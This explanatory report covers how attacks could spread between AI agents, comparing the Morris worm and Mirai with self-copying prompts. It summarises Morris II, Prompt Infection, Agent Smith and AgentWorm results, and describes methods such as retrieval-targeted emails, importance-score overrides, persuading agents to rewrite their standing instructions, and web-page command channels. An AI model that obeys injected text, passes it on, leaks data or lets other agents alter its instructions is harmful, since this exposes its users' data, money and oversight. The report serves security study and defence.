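# How an attack could spread from one AI system to another: worms, botnets and the risk to finance and logistics

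## Worms, botnets and deployed AI systems

An AI agent is a language model with tools, memory and accounts that let it act as well as answer. A company may give an agent access to a mailbox and let it pay invoices, or have it book lorries by exchanging messages with a haulier's agent. Such agents take in text written by outsiders and often send text that other agents will read, so an attacker who gains control of one agent may be able to use it to reach the next. On 1 May 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published joint guidance on these systems. The accompanying notice from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026) linked new security risks to agents' autonomy and their connections with one another.

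Security researchers describe this danger using terms from older computer attacks. A worm is malicious software that copies itself from system to system without a person's help. A botnet is a set of compromised machines or agents that one party can direct, sending them new orders through a command channel. A worm can spread without anyone directing it, and an operator can assemble a botnet by hand, without a worm. A worm from 1988 and a botnet from 2016 illustrate the difference.

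### The Morris worm

On the evening of 2 November 1988, a program written by Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, began breaking into computers on the Internet, which then connected about 60,000 machines. *The Internet Worm Incident* (Spafford, 1991) explains how the program worked and how a worm differs from a virus. A worm runs on its own and passes a fully working version of itself to other machines, while a virus adds itself to another program and does nothing until that program runs.

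The worm found most of its targets from information stored on the machines it entered. Every machine held configuration files and network tables that named other machines, and some held lists of neighbours whose users could log in without a password. The worm used these to build a list of hosts, which it worked through in random order.

The worm tried several ways into each machine and stopped at the first that worked. It first tried to log in without a password, in case the target was set up to trust the machine it was coming from. Next it tried a service for looking up users, which didn't check the length of its input, so an over-long line could overwrite part of the program's memory. Finally it tried the mail-delivery program, which many sites ran with a debugging option left on. That option accepted commands in place of a recipient's address. Between rounds of these attempts, the worm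 guessed passwords on the machine it already occupied and used any it found to try the same person's accounts on other machines. Its guesses came from account names, a built-in list of 432 words and then the machine's own dictionary. Some sites reported that it guessed more than half of their passwords this way.

The worm copied itself in two stages. It first sent a 99-line starter program, which the victim machine compiled and ran. The starter connected back to the machine it had come from and fetched two versions of the main program, one for Sun 3 workstations and one for VAX computers. If either version ran, the new copy loaded itself into memory, deleted its files from the disk and began looking for more machines to infect.

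Nobody could send the worm commands, so its author, Morris, had no way to call it off. He telephoned Andy Sudduth at Harvard, who at 3.34 in the morning posted anonymous advice on stopping it, but the network was by then so loaded that the message took more than a day to get through. The worm also contained code to send a single byte to a computer at Berkeley after roughly one infection in fifteen, but the code was faulty and nothing arrived. Spafford could not tell whether Morris had meant this code to monitor the spread or to throw suspicion on Berkeley.

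The main damage came from overload. When two copies of the worm detected each other on the same machine, one was supposed to quit, but it did so only after a long period of password guessing, and one copy in seven skipped the check. Copies therefore built up on machines. The load on a gateway computer at the University of Utah reached 100, compared with a normal level below 10, and Princeton's main machine crashed. The research institute SRI shut down more than 120 computers. Spafford said only that "thousands" of machines were infected. Many accounts repeat a figure of 6,000, which one participant recalled was based on a guess that a tenth of the network was infected.

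### The Mirai botnet

Mirai spread in a similar way but had an operator. It infected cheap networked devices, mainly home routers, security cameras and video recorders, and used them for distributed denial-of-service attacks, in which many machines flood one target with traffic until it can no longer serve its users. In *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, Antonakakis, April and colleagues tracked Mirai from August 2016 to February 2017 using network sensors, decoy devices and the released source code.

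A device infected with Mirai probed random Internet addresses, skipping a list of ranges written into the code. When another device responded on the port for remote login, Mirai tried ten username and password pairs, drawn at random from a list of 62. Many were factory defaults that the owners had never changed. Mirai sent each successful login to a report server. A separate loader program then logged in, identified the device's processor type and installed the matching version of the malware. The new bot deleted the file it had come from, disguised its process name and shut down rival malware. It then scanned for more victims while waiting for the command server to send a target.

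So Mirai's bots searched for devices, and a central program, the loader, installed the malware on them. This may be why Antonakakis and colleagues call Mirai only "worm-like", while their co-author Bursztein, in *Inside the infamous Mirai IoT Botnet*, calls it both a self-propagating worm and a botnet. Mirai doubled about every 76 minutes in its first hours, compared with 37 minutes for the earlier worm Code Red and nine for Blaster. The researchers give a bottleneck at the loader as one possible reason.

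Even so, Mirai reached 64,500 devices within 20 hours. It settled at 200,000 to 300,000, then peaked at about 600,000 at the end of November 2016. The peak came after someone modified Mirai to exploit a flaw in the remote-management system of home routers. That variant knocked 900,000 Deutsche Telekom routers offline while trying to take them over. By February 2017 the botnet had fallen to roughly 100,000 devices, partly because network operators acted against it.

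Other people could make such changes because Mirai's author had published the source code on 30 September. Antonakakis and colleagues later found 33 groups of command servers that shared no infrastructure, and counted more than 15,000 attacks. The best known, on 21 October, struck Dyn, a company that translated website names into network addresses. Users lost access to sites including Amazon, Netflix, PayPal and Twitter. Bursztein argues, based on the other targets of the botnet that hit Dyn, that its operators were targeting gaming services and disrupted the well-known sites incidentally.

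### The parts of an AI agent

The joint guidance of May 2026 divides an agent into components, which the law firm Reed Smith summarises as a language model, an input stream, tools, permissions, external data sources, memory and an output stream. The discussion below divides an agent slightly differently, based on what an attacker could do with each part.

- **Model.** The language model receives a text and produces a continuation of it. The same model may serve thousands of unrelated customers.
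- **Instructions.** The operator writes standing text that describes the agent's job and its limits, and the software places this text in front of the model at the start of each session.
- **Memory.** Notes, past conversations and documents sit in files or a database, and the software feeds some of them back to the model later.
- **Tools.** These are functions that the model can request, such as a web search, a payment or a command on the computer.
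- **Credentials.** Passwords and access keys let the tools act in the company's name.
- **Channels.** Mail, chat, shared documents and direct connections carry text between this agent and others.

The agent framework is the software that supplies the model with instructions, memory, tools, permissions and message channels. It also carries out the actions specified in the model's output.

A wholesaler might, for example, use an AI agent to pay its suppliers. When an invoice arrives by email, the framework combines the agent's standing instructions, stored notes about the supplier and the email into one text, and passes it to the model. The model's output includes a request to look up the order. The framework runs the lookup with the company's credentials, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. After a few rounds, the agent schedules a payment, writes a note to memory and replies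 to the supplier, whose own agent reads the reply.

When an outsider has written part of the text a model works from, traces of that text may remain in the model's memory and in its reply. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) centres its analysis on this feature. It contrasts older chatbots, which answered a request and kept nothing, with long-running agents, which store text that re-enters their later decisions and affects which tools they use.

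### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text, placed in something an AI system reads, that the system follows as an instruction. The name dates from September 2022 and comes from SQL injection, an old attack on websites in which someone types database commands into a form field. Developers can stop that attack with parameterised queries, which keep what a visitor types separate from the command, so the database treats it only as data.

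Nothing equivalent exists inside a language model, as David C explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. A model processes its whole input as one sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and predicts the next token. The operator's instructions and the supplier's email are both part of that sequence. He gives the example of a recruitment system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a sentence in the CV telling the system to approve it, and the model may treat that sentence like any other instruction.

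Developers can make injections less likely to succeed by training a model to favour the operator's text or by marking outside content as data, though the marks themselves reach the model as more tokens. David C considers it "very possible" that nobody will ever eliminate the weakness completely, which is a judgement about how current models work rather than a proof. Whether or not he is right, as long as some injections succeed, the damage depends on what the agent can do. He says the worst case is whatever an attacker could achieve with direct access to the agent's tools.

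He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". In security, a confused deputy is a program that is tricked into using its privileges on behalf of someone who lacks them. The payments agent fits this description because it can move money and the email's sender cannot.

*The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes direct injection, in which the attacker is the user and types the text, from indirect injection, in which the attacker leaves the text in a web page, document or email that the victim's own agent fetches. Indirect injection matters more for spread because the attacker needs no access to the target. Modern models often refuse requests that look harmful, so an attacker may need further tricks to overcome a refusal. Less of this may be necessary when the request resembles the agent's routine work, such as asking an agent that regularly forwards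 files to forward another.

### Three ways from one system to another

An infected agent can infect other agents through the text it sends. The text may travel by email or chat, or sit in a shared document or database until another agent reads it. An injected instruction that also makes each recipient pass it on is a self-copying prompt. Brodt and colleagues describe email assistants that copied malicious instructions into outgoing mail, and pipelines in which one model's output is the next model's input. The attack needs no ordinary software flaw, because the agents are meant to send and read messages.

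**Shared components.** Agents install software packages, connectors to outside services, and skills, which are packages of instructions and code that add a new ability. A malicious skill reaches everyone who installs it. An attack can also spread from agent to agent this way if an infected agent can alter a component that others use. Coding agents can sometimes do this because they write software. In a demonstration by the security firm Trail of Bits, one of the cases collected by Brodt and colleagues, injected text led GitHub's coding assistant to insert a backdoor that could pass human review. Anyone who installed the resulting software would have installed the backdoor too.

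An attacker who controls the computer an agent runs on controls the agent's memory, instructions and keys without having to manipulate the model. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) distinguishes this kind of attack from self-copying prompts, in which the model is mainly the target or the means of transmission. The worm it studies uses a model to attack other machines, which need not run any AI themselves. The model interprets what it finds out about a target machine, devises an attack to suit it, gains administrator access and starts a new copy of the worm there.

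An attack that starts with injected text can continue by conventional hacking. If the text gets an agent to run a program the attacker chose, the attacker has a foothold on the host. Brodt and colleagues exclude conventional software exploits from their category of "promptware", but note that code execution may begin a second, conventional attack. A company that monitors only its agents' messages would miss that second attack.

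### Shared faults that do not spread

Many AI systems can fail together because of a shared fault, without any of them infecting another. This is called correlated failure. Suppose 500 firms use the same model to screen payments, and an update makes it misread a common invoice format. All 500 start rejecting valid payments on the same morning. The attack on Dyn affected the websites that relied on it in the same way. Mirai infected cameras and routers, and Netflix became unreachable because it depended on Dyn.

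One way to tell an infection from a correlated failure is to ask what would happen if every connection between the affected systems had been cut beforehand. An infection would stay in the first system, but a correlated failure would still happen, because the systems would still share a model or supplier. Timing is also a clue, since infections build up gradually as one system infects another, while a shared fault tends to appear everywhere at once. However, a bad update that rolls out slowly could be mistaken for an infection.

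A deliberate attack may or may not spread from agent to agent. One poisoned web page can compromise every agent that reads it, as Brodt and colleagues point out, and the number of agents may be large. But if none of them passes the instruction on, removing the page stops new cases. Removing the page would achieve much less against a self-copying prompt, because the agents already infected would be spreading it themselves.

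A fault shared by many systems is hard to distinguish in practice from an attack that spreads between them, because uniformity makes both problems worse. The Morris worm ran on only two families of computer. If most companies run agents on a handful of models and frameworks, one bad update could disable many of those agents, and an attack that works on one agent is more likely to work on another.

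### How far the comparison holds

When two colleagues argued from biology that the 1988 program was really a virus, Spafford replied that such analogies take more and more effort to maintain. The same caution applies to using these terms for AI systems, so each one needs checking separately. By Spafford's definitions, a self-copying prompt is partly a virus, because it cannot run without a model to read it. It still counts as a worm in the sense used here if AI systems read it and send it on without a person's help.

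**Vulnerability.** Each software flaw that the Morris worm used was a mistake in a particular program, which a programmer could find and correct. Prompt injection can't be fixed by correcting a line of code, because the weakness lies in how the model handles all text, including the text it ought to obey. Mirai's default passwords are a closer match, since the devices worked as designed and the design was careless. The agent's permissions do differ between deployments, and a company can correct mistakes it makes in setting them.

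**Exploit.** The over-long line that Morris sent to the lookup service gave him control of a VAX but only crashed the same service on a Sun. Injected text is less predictable, because the same words may succeed once and fail the next time. An attacker can also keep rephrasing them, so defenders have no fixed string to search for. In *AgentWorm* (2026), an experimental attack on a widely used agent framework, an infected agent that fails tries again with different wording, up to a set limit. According to *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, earlier AI worms were tied to one platform and could not adapt to different frameworks. Unlike the code of a conventional worm, injected text may also be summarised by an agent, so that paper set out to find text that would still work afterwards.

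**Persistence.** An infection may be harder to clear from an agent than from a camera. Restarting a device removed Mirai, because the malware lived only in working memory, but an agent's memory is designed to survive a restart. Brodt and colleagues distinguish poisoned documents, which take effect only when the agent happens to retrieve them, from poisoned long-term memory, which enters every later conversation. *AgentWorm* uses something like the second. It gets the target to write the malicious text into its own file of standing instructions, which the framework loads at every session without checking where the text came from. Unlike a conventional infection, this leaves no foreign program to remove, only added text in a file that is meant to contain text.

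**Scanning.** Mirai could try random numbers because every device on the Internet has an address drawn from one known range. Agents have no common numbering of that kind. An injected agent finds others through its contacts, shared channels and stored documents, much as the Morris worm read its hosts' lists of neighbours. Brodt and colleagues add that the order of events changes. Conventional attackers survey a target before entering, whereas injected text can get in first and then have the model report what files, tools and other agents are within reach. This should slow an outbreak, since an agent can infect only those it has some way of reaching. On the other hand, its contacts already expect to hear from it. (An agent whose host machine answers connections from the open Internet is an exception, and an attacker can scan for it like any other server.)

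**Command channel.** A botnet needs some way to receive orders. Mirai used central servers, while Hajime, a botnet of the same period, passed updates from bot to bot. An AI agent can receive orders from a web page. Brodt and colleagues describe an October 2024 demonstration in which a researcher planted text in ChatGPT's memory that made it return repeatedly to a page on the code-sharing site GitHub and follow whatever new instructions it found there. They say this requires a lasting foothold and an agent that fetches outside content. To a network monitor, the traffic may look like the agent's ordinary web browsing. The operator's control is less reliable than Mirai's in one respect, because the orders are in prose and the model may misread or refuse them.

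Brodt and colleagues tabulated thirty-six incidents and studies up to January 2026. They credit two with a command channel, meaning a way for attackers to give orders, and neither of those two spread. (Their count of attacks that pass through four or more of their seven stages needs more caution, because they give it as at least twenty-one in the abstract and fifteen in the introduction.) *AgentWorm*, dated March 2026, combined spreading with a command channel in an experiment. Its planted instructions tell the agent to fetch new orders from a web address at startup and to pass the attack on in its messages to others.

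**Patch.** Programmers at Berkeley had a first set of counter-measures for the Morris worm by five the morning after its release, and fixes for all the flaws soon after. A partial repair was not enough. Purdue corrected its mail program but found machines reinfected that afternoon, because the worm had other ways in. Some faults in AI systems can also be patched. For example, developers can change a framework that loads any file as trusted instructions. A provider that runs a model on its own computers can also replace it for every customer at once, which no camera maker could do when Mirai spread in 2016. But a new model will still read instructions and data as one text, and replacing the model does not remove poisoned notes already in an agent's memory, which somebody has to find separately.

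### Measuring spread

Whether an infection dies out or grows depends on its reproduction number, R0, a quantity from epidemiology. It is the average number of new infections caused by one infected system when all the others are still susceptible. For agents a simple version is

R0 = c × p

where c is the number of other agents that an infected agent contacts in one cycle, and p is the chance that a contact infects the recipient. A cycle here means the time from an agent's infection until it stops passing the infection on, perhaps because somebody has cleaned it. Above 1 the infection tends to grow, and below 1 it dies out.

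Suppose, using invented numbers, that an infected purchasing agent writes to 20 others before anyone notices, and one message in ten succeeds. R0 is then 20 × 0.1 = 2. One infection leads to two, then four, and the tenth generation adds about 1,000 new cases. If a filter cuts the success rate to 4 per cent, R0 falls to 0.8, and an outbreak from a single agent ends after an average of about five infections, including the first. But if the attacker tries each target three times with different wording, the chance of at least one success rises to about 11.5 per cent, and R0 rises to 2.3. This last figure assumes that the attempts are independent. A model that ignored one wording may well ignore the next, so the real gain from retrying would probably be smaller.

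Even a large number of contacts is harmless if p is zero. In 1988 the University of Pennsylvania logged 210 attempts by the Morris worm over twelve hours, but none of the machines it attacked was susceptible. Published accounts of AI attacks do not always separate the number of contacts from p. Brodt and colleagues describe the move from isolated injections to spreading ones as a shift from "1:1 to 1:n", meaning that one success can lead to several compromised systems. It is unclear from this phrase how many contacts there were, how many failed and whether the newly infected systems infected others.

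R0 also doesn't measure how fast an infection spreads. Mirai's 76-minute doubling time would have been longer, at the same R0, if each cycle of infection had taken longer. Two agents in a live chat might complete a cycle in seconds, while an agent that opens its mail once a night would need at least a day. And because R0 is an average, it doesn't show how contacts vary between agents. If most agents in a company write to three others and one scheduling agent writes to three thousand, how far the infection spreads may depend mostly on whether it reaches the scheduler.

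## Messages that copy themselves between AI assistants: Morris II and the first experiments

An email can make an AI assistant send the same email to other people. *Not what you've signed up for* (2023) describes an early demonstration in which a user asked an assistant to check for new mail, and one message contained instructions to send those same instructions to every contact. The assistant looked up the contacts and wrote to all of them. One demonstration can't show how often such an attack works or how far the copies spread. Researchers tried to measure this in three experiments in 2024, using models that newer ones have since replaced.

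### How Morris II copies itself

In *Here Comes The AI Worm*, Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024) built a worm called Morris II to attack email assistants that use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). RAG gives a model relevant documents with each request, so that it isn't limited to its training and what the user types. An embedding model converts each stored document into a list of numbers that represents its content. When a request arrives, the software converts it in the same way, finds the k stored documents with the most similar numbers, and gives them to the model with the request. An email assistant can use RAG to look up earlier messages about a customer before drafting a reply.

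The store also contains emails from outsiders. As *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (2025) points out, any document in the mailbox may end up in the model's input, even one from a sender who has no right to read anything there. Morris II exploits this in four steps:

1. The attacker emails a self-copying prompt to a user, whose assistant automatically adds the email to its store.
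2. A colleague later writes to the user. The assistant searches the store for related messages, and the attacker's email is among the k closest.
3. The model reads the colleague's email and the retrieved ones together, and follows the attacker's instructions. Its draft contains an ordinary reply, private details from the other retrieved emails and a copy of the instructions.
4. The user sends the reply, and the colleague's assistant adds it to its own store.

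Cohen and colleagues describe the copying roughly as

G(a ‖ x ‖ b) → a′ ‖ x ‖ y ‖ b′

where G is the model, x is the self-copying prompt, y is the harmful output and the other letters stand for ordinary text. The sign ‖ joins pieces of text together. Because x comes out unchanged, the output can infect the next assistant that reads it. The prompt itself has three parts: a jailbreak, which is wording that gets a model to ignore its restrictions, an instruction to copy the prompt, and a harmful task.

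The worm changes only the text of an email, not its destination, so the private details go to whoever the user was writing to and not to the attacker. Cohen and colleagues therefore say the purpose of such a leak is to embarrass the users.

They also tested an image attachment with a hidden prompt, using the model LLaVA. In that design, the assistant chose its next action based on the model's output, so the image could trigger its own forwarding immediately instead of staying in a store until a related email arrived.

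### How often it spread

In the first version of the paper, Cohen and colleagues tested GPT-4 and Gemini Pro on 50 emails from one author's account. They multiplied the chance that the assistant retrieved the infected email by the chance that the model then copied the prompt and leaked data. Gemini Pro's results varied with the number of emails retrieved each time.

| Emails retrieved (k) | Chance of retrieving the infected email | Chance of copying the prompt and leaking data | Rate of spread |
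|---|---|---|---|
| 5–15 | 5–10% | 100% | one email in 10–20 |
| 20–30 | 20–60% | 40–80% | one email in 2–5 |
| 35–50 | 65–100% | 0–30% | one email in 10 |

When the assistant retrieved more emails (a larger k), it was more likely to pick up the infected one, but the model was less likely to copy it, so the worm spread best at middling values of k. The top figure of one email in two looks too high, because the highest retrieval rate and the highest copying rate would have to occur at the same k.

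In a revised version, Cohen and colleagues tested the worm with Gemini 1.5 Flash and emails from 20 employees of Enron, the collapsed American energy company. Each employee's store held 100 real emails and one infected email. Over 3,000 runs, the assistant replied to emails, expanded short drafts or wrote new emails from a subject line. When the assistant retrieved 20 emails, the worm spread in about one in five replies and expanded drafts. It spread less often in emails written from a subject line, because these subject lines had less in common with the infected email.

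The opening words of the infected email greatly affected how often the assistant retrieved it. When the assistant retrieved 70 per cent of the stored emails, it picked up a version that began with a paragraph about Enron 77.1 per cent of the time, compared with 19.5 per cent for one that began with congratulations. But an email chosen at random would have been retrieved 70 per cent of the time, so even the Enron version did only slightly better than chance.

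The experiments varied k, the number of emails retrieved, but kept the store at 101 emails. Twenty emails are about a fifth of that store, but only 0.2 per cent of a mailbox of 10,000. If the infected email ranked no better than chance in a large mailbox, the assistant would almost never retrieve it. An attacker could improve the odds by writing about the target's current business.

If one email in five spreads the worm, R0 is above 1 only when an infected assistant writes to more than five people with vulnerable assistants before somebody cleans it. The 2025 conference version of *Here Comes the AI Worm* renames the worm RAGworm and reports that each infected client compromises 20 new ones within one to three days. If the one-in-five rate still applied, infecting 20 clients would take about 100 AI-written emails to different people, which seems more likely for a customer-service mailbox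 than for an individual's.

Cohen and colleagues also tested how well the prompt survived repeated copying. They passed it along 50 chains of 20 employees and put it in the model's input at every hop instead of relying on the search to find it. Up to the eleventh hop, over 90 per cent of outputs contained both an exact copy and leaked data. Success then fell to between 40 and 80 per cent by the twentieth hop, depending on k. In a comparison of four models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet stayed near 100 per cent throughout, while Gemini 1.5 Pro fell to 64 per cent. These figures may understate success because a slightly altered prompt could still work, but they also exclude retrieval, which any real chain would depend on.

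Some of the leaked data was wrong. When Gemini 1.5 Flash had ten emails to draw on, 26 per cent of the addresses it listed did not appear in any of them. With 100 emails, the share rose to 37 per cent.

### The Virtual Donkey detector

A self-copying prompt appears in both the model's input and its output, so Cohen and colleagues proposed a detector, called the Virtual Donkey, that compares each draft with every email in the input using three standard measures of text overlap. A small statistical classifier then uses the highest scores to decide whether to warn the user. The detector is fast and uses little compute because it doesn't call the model again.

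They trained the classifier on 70 per cent of a set of 10,000 drafts, half of them infected, and tested it on the rest. When they set the threshold to catch every infected draft, the classifier wrongly flagged 1.5 per cent of the harmless ones. Almost every warning would be a false alarm in ordinary mail, because infected drafts would be so rare.

The detector did worse on unfamiliar emails. On Hillary Clinton's emails from her time as US Secretary of State, it caught 93.6 per cent of infected drafts at its default threshold and wrongly flagged 12.3 per cent of harmless ones. Catching every infected draft would have meant flagging 86.4 per cent of the harmless ones. Cohen and colleagues did not test the detector against attackers who adapt to it. A prompt that changed its wording with each copy would overlap less with its source, though it might also stop working.

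### Prompt Infection

Morris II spreads between different people's mailboxes. Lee and Tiwari (2024), in *Prompt Infection*, studied agents that work together inside one application and pass text directly to one another. Only the first agent read the outside document, which was an email, PDF or web page. Other agents, such as a summariser, an editor and a writer, then worked on the result in turn. Lee and Tiwari tested whether an instruction hidden in the document could reach these other agents.

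Their prompt told each agent to abandon its task, carry out any part of the attack meant for its role and pass the same prompt on. It also had a section for collecting data. In a data theft, a database agent added personal records to this section, and a coding agent further along wrote code to send them to the attacker. In the other attacks, the last agent gave the user a malicious link or false information but left out the prompt, so the user saw no sign of it.

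Lee and Tiwari tested GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo on 360 pairs of user requests and attacks, with data theft tested separately. They compared a self-copying prompt with one that did not copy itself. When every agent could see the full message history, copying raised the attack's success rate by 13.92 per cent for GPT-4o and 209 per cent for GPT-3.5 Turbo. In data theft tests with more than three agents, however, the prompt that did not copy itself did better by 8.48 per cent on average, probably because copying gave each agent more to get wrong.

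Copying mattered more when each agent saw only part of the history. The self-copying prompt succeeded about 20 per cent less often than before, but the non-copying version rarely got beyond two agents. In this arrangement, the attack ends if any agent fails to pass the prompt on. For example, if each of four handovers worked 90 per cent of the time, the whole attack would work about 66 per cent of the time.

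Lee and Tiwari argue that a stronger model is not necessarily safer. GPT-4o was better than GPT-3.5 at ignoring the self-copying prompt, but once infected it copied the prompt more accurately and carried out the harmful task more reliably. They say GPT-4o ignored 66 per cent of self-copying attacks and GPT-3.5 ignored 9 per cent. These figures come from a breakdown of failed attacks, though, so they are probably percentages of failed attacks, not of all attacks.

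In a second experiment, Lee and Tiwari simulated a town of 10 to 50 GPT-4o agents that talked in random pairs. Each agent had its own memory and retrieved the three entries that scored highest for relevance, recency and importance. A language model rated importance from 1 to 10. Starting from one infected agent, the prompt reached all 10 agents in 4.7 turns, and in a town of 20 it reached every agent in 6.3 turns. The number of infected agents grew logistically, nearly exponentially at first and then more slowly as fewer uninfected agents remained.

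The prompt spread this way only when it included a line telling the rating model to give it the top score. Without that line, GPT-4o rated the prompt's importance at 1.94 on average, other memories displaced it, and the infection died out after three turns. So an infection can fail because agents stop retrieving the prompt, even if they obey it whenever they read it.

As a defence, Lee and Tiwari labelled each message with the name of the agent that wrote it. The label alone reduced the attacks' success rate by only 5 per cent. Using the label with a special symbol that marked agents' text stopped every attack they tried. This result calls for caution, because the symbol alone had also stopped every attack until they designed a way around it, after which 76 per cent of attacks succeeded.

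### Agent Smith

Gu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) spread an image instead of text in *Agent Smith*, which simulated up to a million agents. The agents ran on LLaVA-1.5, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Each agent had a short chat history and an album of up to ten images. In every round the software paired the agents at random. One agent in each pair picked an image from its album and asked a question about it, and the other answered and saved the image in its own album.

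Gu and colleagues made small changes to an image so that agents would pick it whatever they planned to discuss, and would produce a harmful sentence the researchers had chosen when they saw it. The software passed the image on as part of the normal chat, so the model never had to copy it and copying errors could not build up as they did with Morris II.

They modelled the spread with the equation

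dc/dt = βc(1 − c)/2 − γc

where c is the share of agents that are carriers, meaning infected agents that can pass the infection on, whether or not they do harm themselves. β is the chance that a carrier infects its partner when it asks the question, and γ is the chance that a carrier recovers in a given round, for example because newer images have pushed the infected one out of its album. The first term is halved because a carrier asks the question in only half of its chats.

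While almost all other agents are uninfected, a carrier infects β/2 agents per round and stays infected for an average of 1/γ rounds, so R0 is β/(2γ). The infection dies out if R0 is at most 1, or equivalently if β ≤ 2γ. Otherwise the share of carriers settles at 1 − 2γ/β. With illustrative values of β = 0.8 and γ = 0.1, R0 is 4 and three-quarters of the agents end up as carriers.

In groups of 256 agents with varied conversations, between 81 and 87 per cent produced the harmful sentence in round 16, and about 98 per cent did so in round 24. Reducing the album to two images cut the round-16 figure to between 44 and 56 per cent, because agents lost the infected image sooner. The researchers also tried text injections for comparison, and these infected no agents. The image also spread through a population split evenly between LLaVA and another model, InstructBLIP, after Gu and colleagues designed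 it to work on both.

In some attacks with smaller changes to the image, the image still spread quickly, but the agents carrying it rarely produced the exact harmful sentence. Anyone monitoring only for that sentence would have missed most of the infected agents.

In the largest simulation, almost all of a million agents were infected within 27 to 31 rounds. The abstract attributes this to infecting a single agent, but Gu and colleagues put the image in 1,024 albums at the start to save computing time. Starting with one agent would still have led to an outbreak, but according to their formula it would have taken about 14 more rounds even in ideal conditions.

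### Artificial conditions and later tests

None of these experiments attacked a product in use. Cohen and colleagues wrote their own simple email client to avoid releasing a worm. They called Morris II a "zero-click" worm. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) explains that this means only that the recipient doesn't have to open an attachment or follow a link. The assistant must still store, retrieve and process the email. A person who checks each draft before sending it can see the leaked details, but that check is lost if the assistant sends replies on its own.

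The simulated populations were also unusually easy to infect, because agents met at random instead of dealing mainly with a few regular contacts. The attacker had no lasting control of the agents' standing instructions, something *AgentWorm* later achieved.

Cohen and colleagues expected worms of this kind to appear outside the laboratory within two to three years, according to The Decoder's *Researchers develop generative AI worm that can steal data and send spam*. In April 2025, *Responsible Development of Offensive AI* repeated the Morris II attack on Falcon3, a newer model released in December 2024, and found that it still worked. The infected email also resembled some ordinary emails in the store, which would make it harder to detect by its content. Falcon3 is now nearly two years old, so we can infer little from this result about the strongest models of late 2026.

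More recently, *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (September 2026) tested 14 ways of injecting instructions into a system of six cooperating agents. Attacks succeeded 31.2 per cent of the time at first and 4.2 per cent after four changes to the system's design. The test did not repeat Prompt Infection, and a successful injection does not necessarily copy itself. But the results suggest that agents in 2026 could still be vulnerable to instructions from one another, and that the design of the system around the model made a large difference.

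## AgentWorm: a self-spreading attack on a widely used agent framework

The 2024 experiments ran on programs that the researchers wrote or assembled themselves. In *ClawWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) attacked software that people were already using. They tested a worm that spread between copies of OpenClaw, a popular agent framework, in 1,800 trials with four language models. The latest version of the paper, renamed *AgentWorm*, adds a fifth model and revises the forecast of how far the worm would spread.

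### OpenClaw

OpenClaw is open-source software that runs an AI agent on the user's own computer. The user gives it orders through a messaging app such as WhatsApp or Telegram. The agent can read email, browse the web, run commands and keep working in the background. The developer Peter Steinberger released it as Clawdbot in November 2025, according to Xakep's *ИИ-агент или угроза?* (2026), a Russian history of the project's security problems. He renamed it Moltbot after Anthropic objected that the name sounded too much like its model Claude, then OpenClaw a few days later. He says he built it in a few weeks without much testing. The project's security adviser, Jamieson O'Reilly, says in Infosecurity Magazine's *What CISOs Should Know (And Do) About OpenClaw* that he would "by no means" give an OpenClaw agent unfettered access to his business.

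Each agent has a folder of plain text files, some for its standing instructions and others for its memory. The agent can edit the instruction files, so a user who wants a new morning routine can ask for it. Most skills come from ClawHub, a public marketplace. According to The Decoder's *Malicious skills turn AI agent OpenClaw into a malware delivery system*, ClawHub now scans every skill for malware, but the scan can't catch targeted attacks written in ordinary language.

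Estimates of the number of OpenClaw copies differ widely. *AgentWorm* uses the project's own figure of 40,000 active copies in April 2026, while *ASTELD* (2026) cites reports of more than 500,000 copies reachable from the open Internet in late March. OpenClaw's designers meant each copy to accept connections only from the computer it runs on, but many owners had exposed theirs to the Internet by mistake or by choice. An attacker could break into some of these without a worm.

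### Changing an agent's standing instructions

The attacker in *AgentWorm* can post in a group chat that agents read, publish a skill on ClawHub and put up a web page. The attacker has no access to any agent's files and knows only what is public about OpenClaw.

An infected agent first asks another agent in the chat to change its standing instructions, presenting the change as routine setup. If the target hesitates, the infected agent continues the conversation for up to eight turns and can restart it twice. The target's written reasoning often treats the request as a legitimate update, because OpenClaw has no reliable way to mark which messages carry the owner's authority. The researchers therefore don't regard the attack as a jailbreak.

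The planted text contains a task for the agent to carry out when it starts up and a rule to pass the whole text on when it takes part in a shared chat. At the next restart, the framework loads the altered file and the agent performs the task. Later, when the agent replies to somebody in a chat, it follows the rule and sends the text to the other agents there. The two parts work independently, so an agent can spread the text even if something stops it from performing the task.

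The researchers tried three routes from agent to agent. In the web route, the infected agent shared a link to a page containing the text. In the skill route, it recommended a ClawHub skill whose setup steps added the text. In the direct route, it wrote the text into the chat. The web and skill routes give every victim the same original text, whereas the direct route relies on each model to copy it accurately.

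The researchers combined each route with three payloads, the harmful tasks performed at startup. One collected details of the host computer, another wasted computing power and paid-for model use, and the third opened a command channel by fetching new instructions from a web page.

### Results of the 2,250 trials

The researchers tested five models with three routes and three payloads, running each of the 45 combinations 50 times. Four of the models were among the ten most used with OpenClaw on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models. The fifth was Nemotron-3-Super from Nvidia, which has its own approach to safety training. The copies of OpenClaw ran on one computer but shared no files and could reach one another only through a simulated chat service. The researchers infected the first agent by hand and reset everything between trials.

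A trial counted as a success only if the target changed its instructions, ran the payload after a restart and then included the attack in its reply to an ordinary message. By this standard 63 per cent of trials succeeded.

| Model | Changed its instructions | Ran the payload | Passed the attack on | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax-M2.5 | 96% | 89% | 95% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 92% | 85% | 89% | 78% |
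| GLM-5 | 64% | 61% | 63% | 56% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 66% | 62% | 64% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 65% | 48% | 55% | 40% |

Kimi-K2.5 passed the attack on more often than it ran the payload. It often accepted the planted text and then refused the suspicious command at startup, but still followed the rule about chat messages. A company watching only for harmful commands would miss agents that spread the attack without running the payload.

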